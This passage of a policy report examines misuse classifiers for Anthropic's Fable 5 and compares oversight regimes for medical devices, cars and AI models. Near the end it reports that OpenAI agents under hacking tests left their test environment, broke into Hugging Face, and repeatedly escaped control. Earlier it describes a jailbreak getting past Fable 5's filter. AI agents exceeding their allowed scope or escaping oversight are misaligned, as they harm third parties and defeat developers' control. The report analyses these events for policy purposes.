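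The government thus accepted much less than a filter that nobody can bypass. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about attacks that people haven't invented yet.

The repair also made the model less useful, because the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which are much of the model's use. Anthropic gave no figure, but even a small increase would affect many people.

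Anthropic explained that it sets its thresholds to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak may get through the margin without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic places Amazon's finding in this category. A wide margin gives the developer some warning, because attackers are likely to get through it before they reach anything dangerous. But people outside the company see a broken safeguard either way, and they can't easily tell whether the jailbreak got past more than the margin.

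Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. The pre-release tests had asked mainly whether testers could find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said openly that narrower ones would turn up, so the discovery of one was no surprise to the company, while the government treated it as a national security threat. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

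- how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find or learn it

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point if other models can do the same work. Companies benefit from a scale that makes their own failures look minor, so it matters who does the scoring. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, opened a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and set up a team to watch for such reports around the clock.

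### Loosening the biology filter

On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the filter on biology. In the company's tests, the change reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology at first because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that skilled attackers can make such work look like ordinary research. Medical research can also look alarming. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

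Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Simply raising the threshold for blocking would also have let more dangerous requests through. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a biology lesson. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for most professional biology. Anthropic reported that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and risky requests, but did not report how many it misses. The 85% figure therefore measures convenience, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the filter became less safe.

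Starting with a broad filter and loosening it has a clear advantage over starting with a narrow one and tightening it. A student whose question is wrongly blocked gets a poorer answer until the company corrects the filter, but no correction can undo letting through an answer that helps someone make a weapon. Anthropic estimated that perfecting the biology filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it earlier gave people in other fields the model sooner, but biologists got poorer answers for two months.

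Another remedy is to check the person as well as the request. Anthropic gives less restricted versions of its models to approved security organisations and some biologists. If harmful requests are much rarer among approved users, the same filter will produce far fewer correct alarms for each false one, which is a reason to block less. But somebody untrustworthy might be approved, as the government feared had happened with Mythos Preview.

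### The pause in November

Amodei disclosed in his essay of 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable models) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had already delayed some launches. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

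This pause is separate from the six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, although some news coverage confused the two. The six-week delay applies to training the next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The release pause has no fixed length and depends on how quickly the classifiers improve.

A filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. If the next model made each harmful request that gets through ten times as damaging, the filter would have to miss a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same, blocking 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99%. Anthropic could try widening the safety margin again, as it did in June, but that would block more harmless work, and customers had already complained. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but it takes time to build.

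*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, who had once been close allies. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. The company still gives up sales while it waits, and its customers go without whatever the new models could do for them. In exchange, it can look for weaknesses in the new filters before millions of people can, and without a 90-minute deadline.

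## Who must test before release: medicine, vehicles and AI models

Anthropic itself decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough when it released the model in June 2026, and the US government had to use export controls to stop it. A company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays in the United States usually needs the government's permission first. Carmakers need approval before selling a new model in Europe but not in the United States, where the government can make them recall dangerous cars.

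Most of these rules concern ordinary performance. Some also cover deliberate attacks, but none sets a robust accuracy that a classifier has to reach.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before anyone can sell it. The maker runs the tests, and the FDA examines the results. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness directly.

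Comparison with an older device shows little about how well a new one resists attacks, because the older one may never have faced any. Since 2023, federal law has separately required the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also lists threats specific to AI, including altered inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. But guidance is not binding, and the law sets no limit on how often such inputs may succeed.

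Federal law does not require FDA clearance for certain programs that only advise clinicians, and Epic's sepsis program reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance.

A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to submit it to the FDA again, which is awkward for classifiers that need frequent retraining. The FDA therefore lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

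Suppose a maker expects hospitals to buy new tissue scanners. The plan could say that the maker will retrain the classifier on slides from each new scanner, and release the new version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the old one, with no more false positives. Updates that meet these conditions would need no further review. Using the classifier for a different disease would need a new review, because the plan does not cover that use.

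A plan could cover attacks in the same way, but the maker would have to describe the repair before knowing what the attack was. The maker would also have to state how much clean accuracy the repair may sacrifice, since adversarial training usually lowers it. The FDA does not normally require a new review for a routine security patch. Retraining a classifier is different because it can also change the diagnoses of ordinary patients.

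Recalls suggest that FDA review misses a fair number of faults. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. A recall often means a software correction, so the device may stay in use. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement, and the recalls mainly affected devices with no reported clinical validation.

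### Vehicles

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration may test the cars afterwards, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. The standards deal mainly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They did not require anyone to check whether the camera in a 2016 Tesla would misread a speed limit sign with tape on it.

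Recalls can work quickly when a company controls its whole fleet. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software had wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo updated its cars over the next few weeks and filed a recall in February 2024.

This approach works less well for attacks. Two similar crashes point to a fault in the software, but a crash after someone alters a sign may look like a crime by an outsider. It is unclear whether a regulator would call a sign reader defective if it fails only on altered signs.

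States can add their own checks. California requires companies to get a permit before running driverless cars on its roads. In October 2023, it suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

The EU requires each new type of car to be approved before sale. A national authority, usually working with a specialist testing company, checks examples of the car, and its approval is valid in all member states. Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have also had to meet United Nations rules on cybersecurity and software updates. The carmaker has to identify threats, test its countermeasures and watch for attacks on cars in use. These rules mainly address hackers who break into a car's electronics, and they do not require tests with altered road signs.

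The two systems differ most clearly in how they handle software updates. An American carmaker can send new driving software to its cars overnight and deal with complaints later. Under the UN rules, a carmaker must first check whether an update affects anything the approval covers. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the carmaker sends the update. This gives European drivers some protection against a bad update, but it may also delay repairs.

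### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in many industries. It treats a system as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or assessing credit, or if it is a safety component of certain products. The credit category excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so the high-risk rules usually won't apply to a bank's fraud filter.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and it must also resist outsiders who try to alter its output. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

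Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains no perturbation budget, list of attacks or minimum robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. Once the EU has published a standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the Act (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

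The standards may therefore largely determine which attacks companies test against. If they prescribe a fixed set, a system could pass by hiding its gradient, as many published defences once did. Requiring adaptive attacks would be more demanding, but an assessor would then have to judge whether the developer had tried hard enough to break the system.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, partly because these standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the new dates. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the requirements, and who carries it out depends on the kind of system.

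| Use of the AI system | Who checks it before release | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit assessment | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition and other biometrics | The developer may do it if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | An outside body, as part of the normal check on the device | 2 August 2028 |
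| Machinery | Depends on the machinery rules, which will include equivalent requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | National approval authorities, under future vehicle rules | No date set |

For hiring and credit systems, the developer therefore both runs the tests and judges the results. *Article 43* allows the European Commission to require outside checks for these systems later, depending partly on how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

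The stop sign covered in stickers is probably the best-known adversarial example, but Article 15 does not directly apply to the software that reads signs in cars. According to the Omnibus regulation, vehicle laws will include matching requirements "in due course". Since 27 July 2026, the EU has had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The regulation also lets member states allow real-world tests of such systems to see whether they would meet the requirements.

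A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of purpose or software architecture as examples. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the developer planned and assessed at the start do not count as substantial modifications. This exception works much like the FDA's change control plans and has the same limitation, because nobody can describe the repair for an unknown attack in advance.

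Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, because redesigning a vulnerable classifier to resist attacks might subject it to the full assessment.

The Act also provides for correction after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that developers of high-risk systems must still have a plan for monitoring them in use. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans by September 2027. Authorities can order a company to withdraw a system from the market.

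Two other parts of the Act already apply to AI models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them with deliberate attacks and document the results. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the developer intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

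The Omnibus regulation's explanation of its ban comes close to a rule on jailbreaks. A developer's safeguards are adequate if they match the best current practice and sufficiently reduce the chance of the banned images, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. If somebody still gets past the safeguards, the developer must make reasonable corrections. The EU accepts that a filter may fail, whereas US officials reportedly demanded that nobody be able to bypass Fable 5's. Which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the model, because a developer cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded.

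### AI models in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Most of its duties apply only to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to Lawfare, New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold.

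SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and to say how far outsiders took part in them. The company must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The plan must address misuse, but the law does not require any particular test against jailbreaks. The company chooses its own tests and does not need the state's approval to release the model.

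A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its own plan, and disputes will depend on what the plan means. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body that tests these models. It has tested models by agreement with their developers and examined Fable 5's safeguards before the model's return. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would make CAISI the government's primary institution for the safety of the most capable models.

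One proposal from 2026 would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it because CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The protection would then depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. If five companies each released a model every two months, and each evaluation occupied one team for four weeks, the evaluations would take 120 weeks of work a year, more than two teams could do. The institute suggests that with so few leading companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

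ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes letting the government go to court to block a model's development, internal use or public use if other safeguards failed to prevent a serious threat. A judge would provide an independent check, but a court case could take too long when the danger is urgent.

Amodei has gone further, calling for binding tests like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Under his proposal, a model that failed could have its release "blocked or reversed". *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported the proposal on 10 June, two days before the government restricted his company's models. In his November essay, Amodei made testing and auditing one of five principles for new laws.

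In the system Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, government agencies or government-licensed private testers would examine leading models for dangers involving biology, computer attacks, loss of human control and national security. The government could block a release or an internal training run, but it would have to follow a defined procedure, which Amodei wants in order to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would also have to assess the risks of each leading model when they began training it or using it internally.

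Another of Amodei's principles would let a qualified agency block models that reach certain levels of ability without safeguards to match. Parekh says that this principle and the testing principle, which includes a power to block training, together come close to a licence to train. A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, and these powers would address that risk, which rules that apply only at release do not. But the agency would need experts who could judge an unfinished model, and its tests would have the same limits as everyone else's.

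OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but according to Parekh they proposed no role for government or means of enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but any law would still need the president's signature.

### California's suit against OpenAI

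Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with safety rules. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a failure during testing. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skill had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

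The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its experimental models, tested the models involved in the attack in an environment with known flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

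The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. It wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger and pay penalties. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

The case shows that a model can be dangerous before it is released. SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But it generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore not have been reportable.

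In a lawsuit, a court can decide afterwards whether a developer took reasonable care with dangers it knew about, even if no one had listed the right tests in advance. After two decades of research, a developer could hardly claim not to have known about adversarial examples. But the state has to prove its allegations, which may take years, and penalties do not prevent the original harm.

Part of the case also depends on what OpenAI had told the public. A company that promised less would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone. SB 53 makes it harder to avoid liability by promising less, because it requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.
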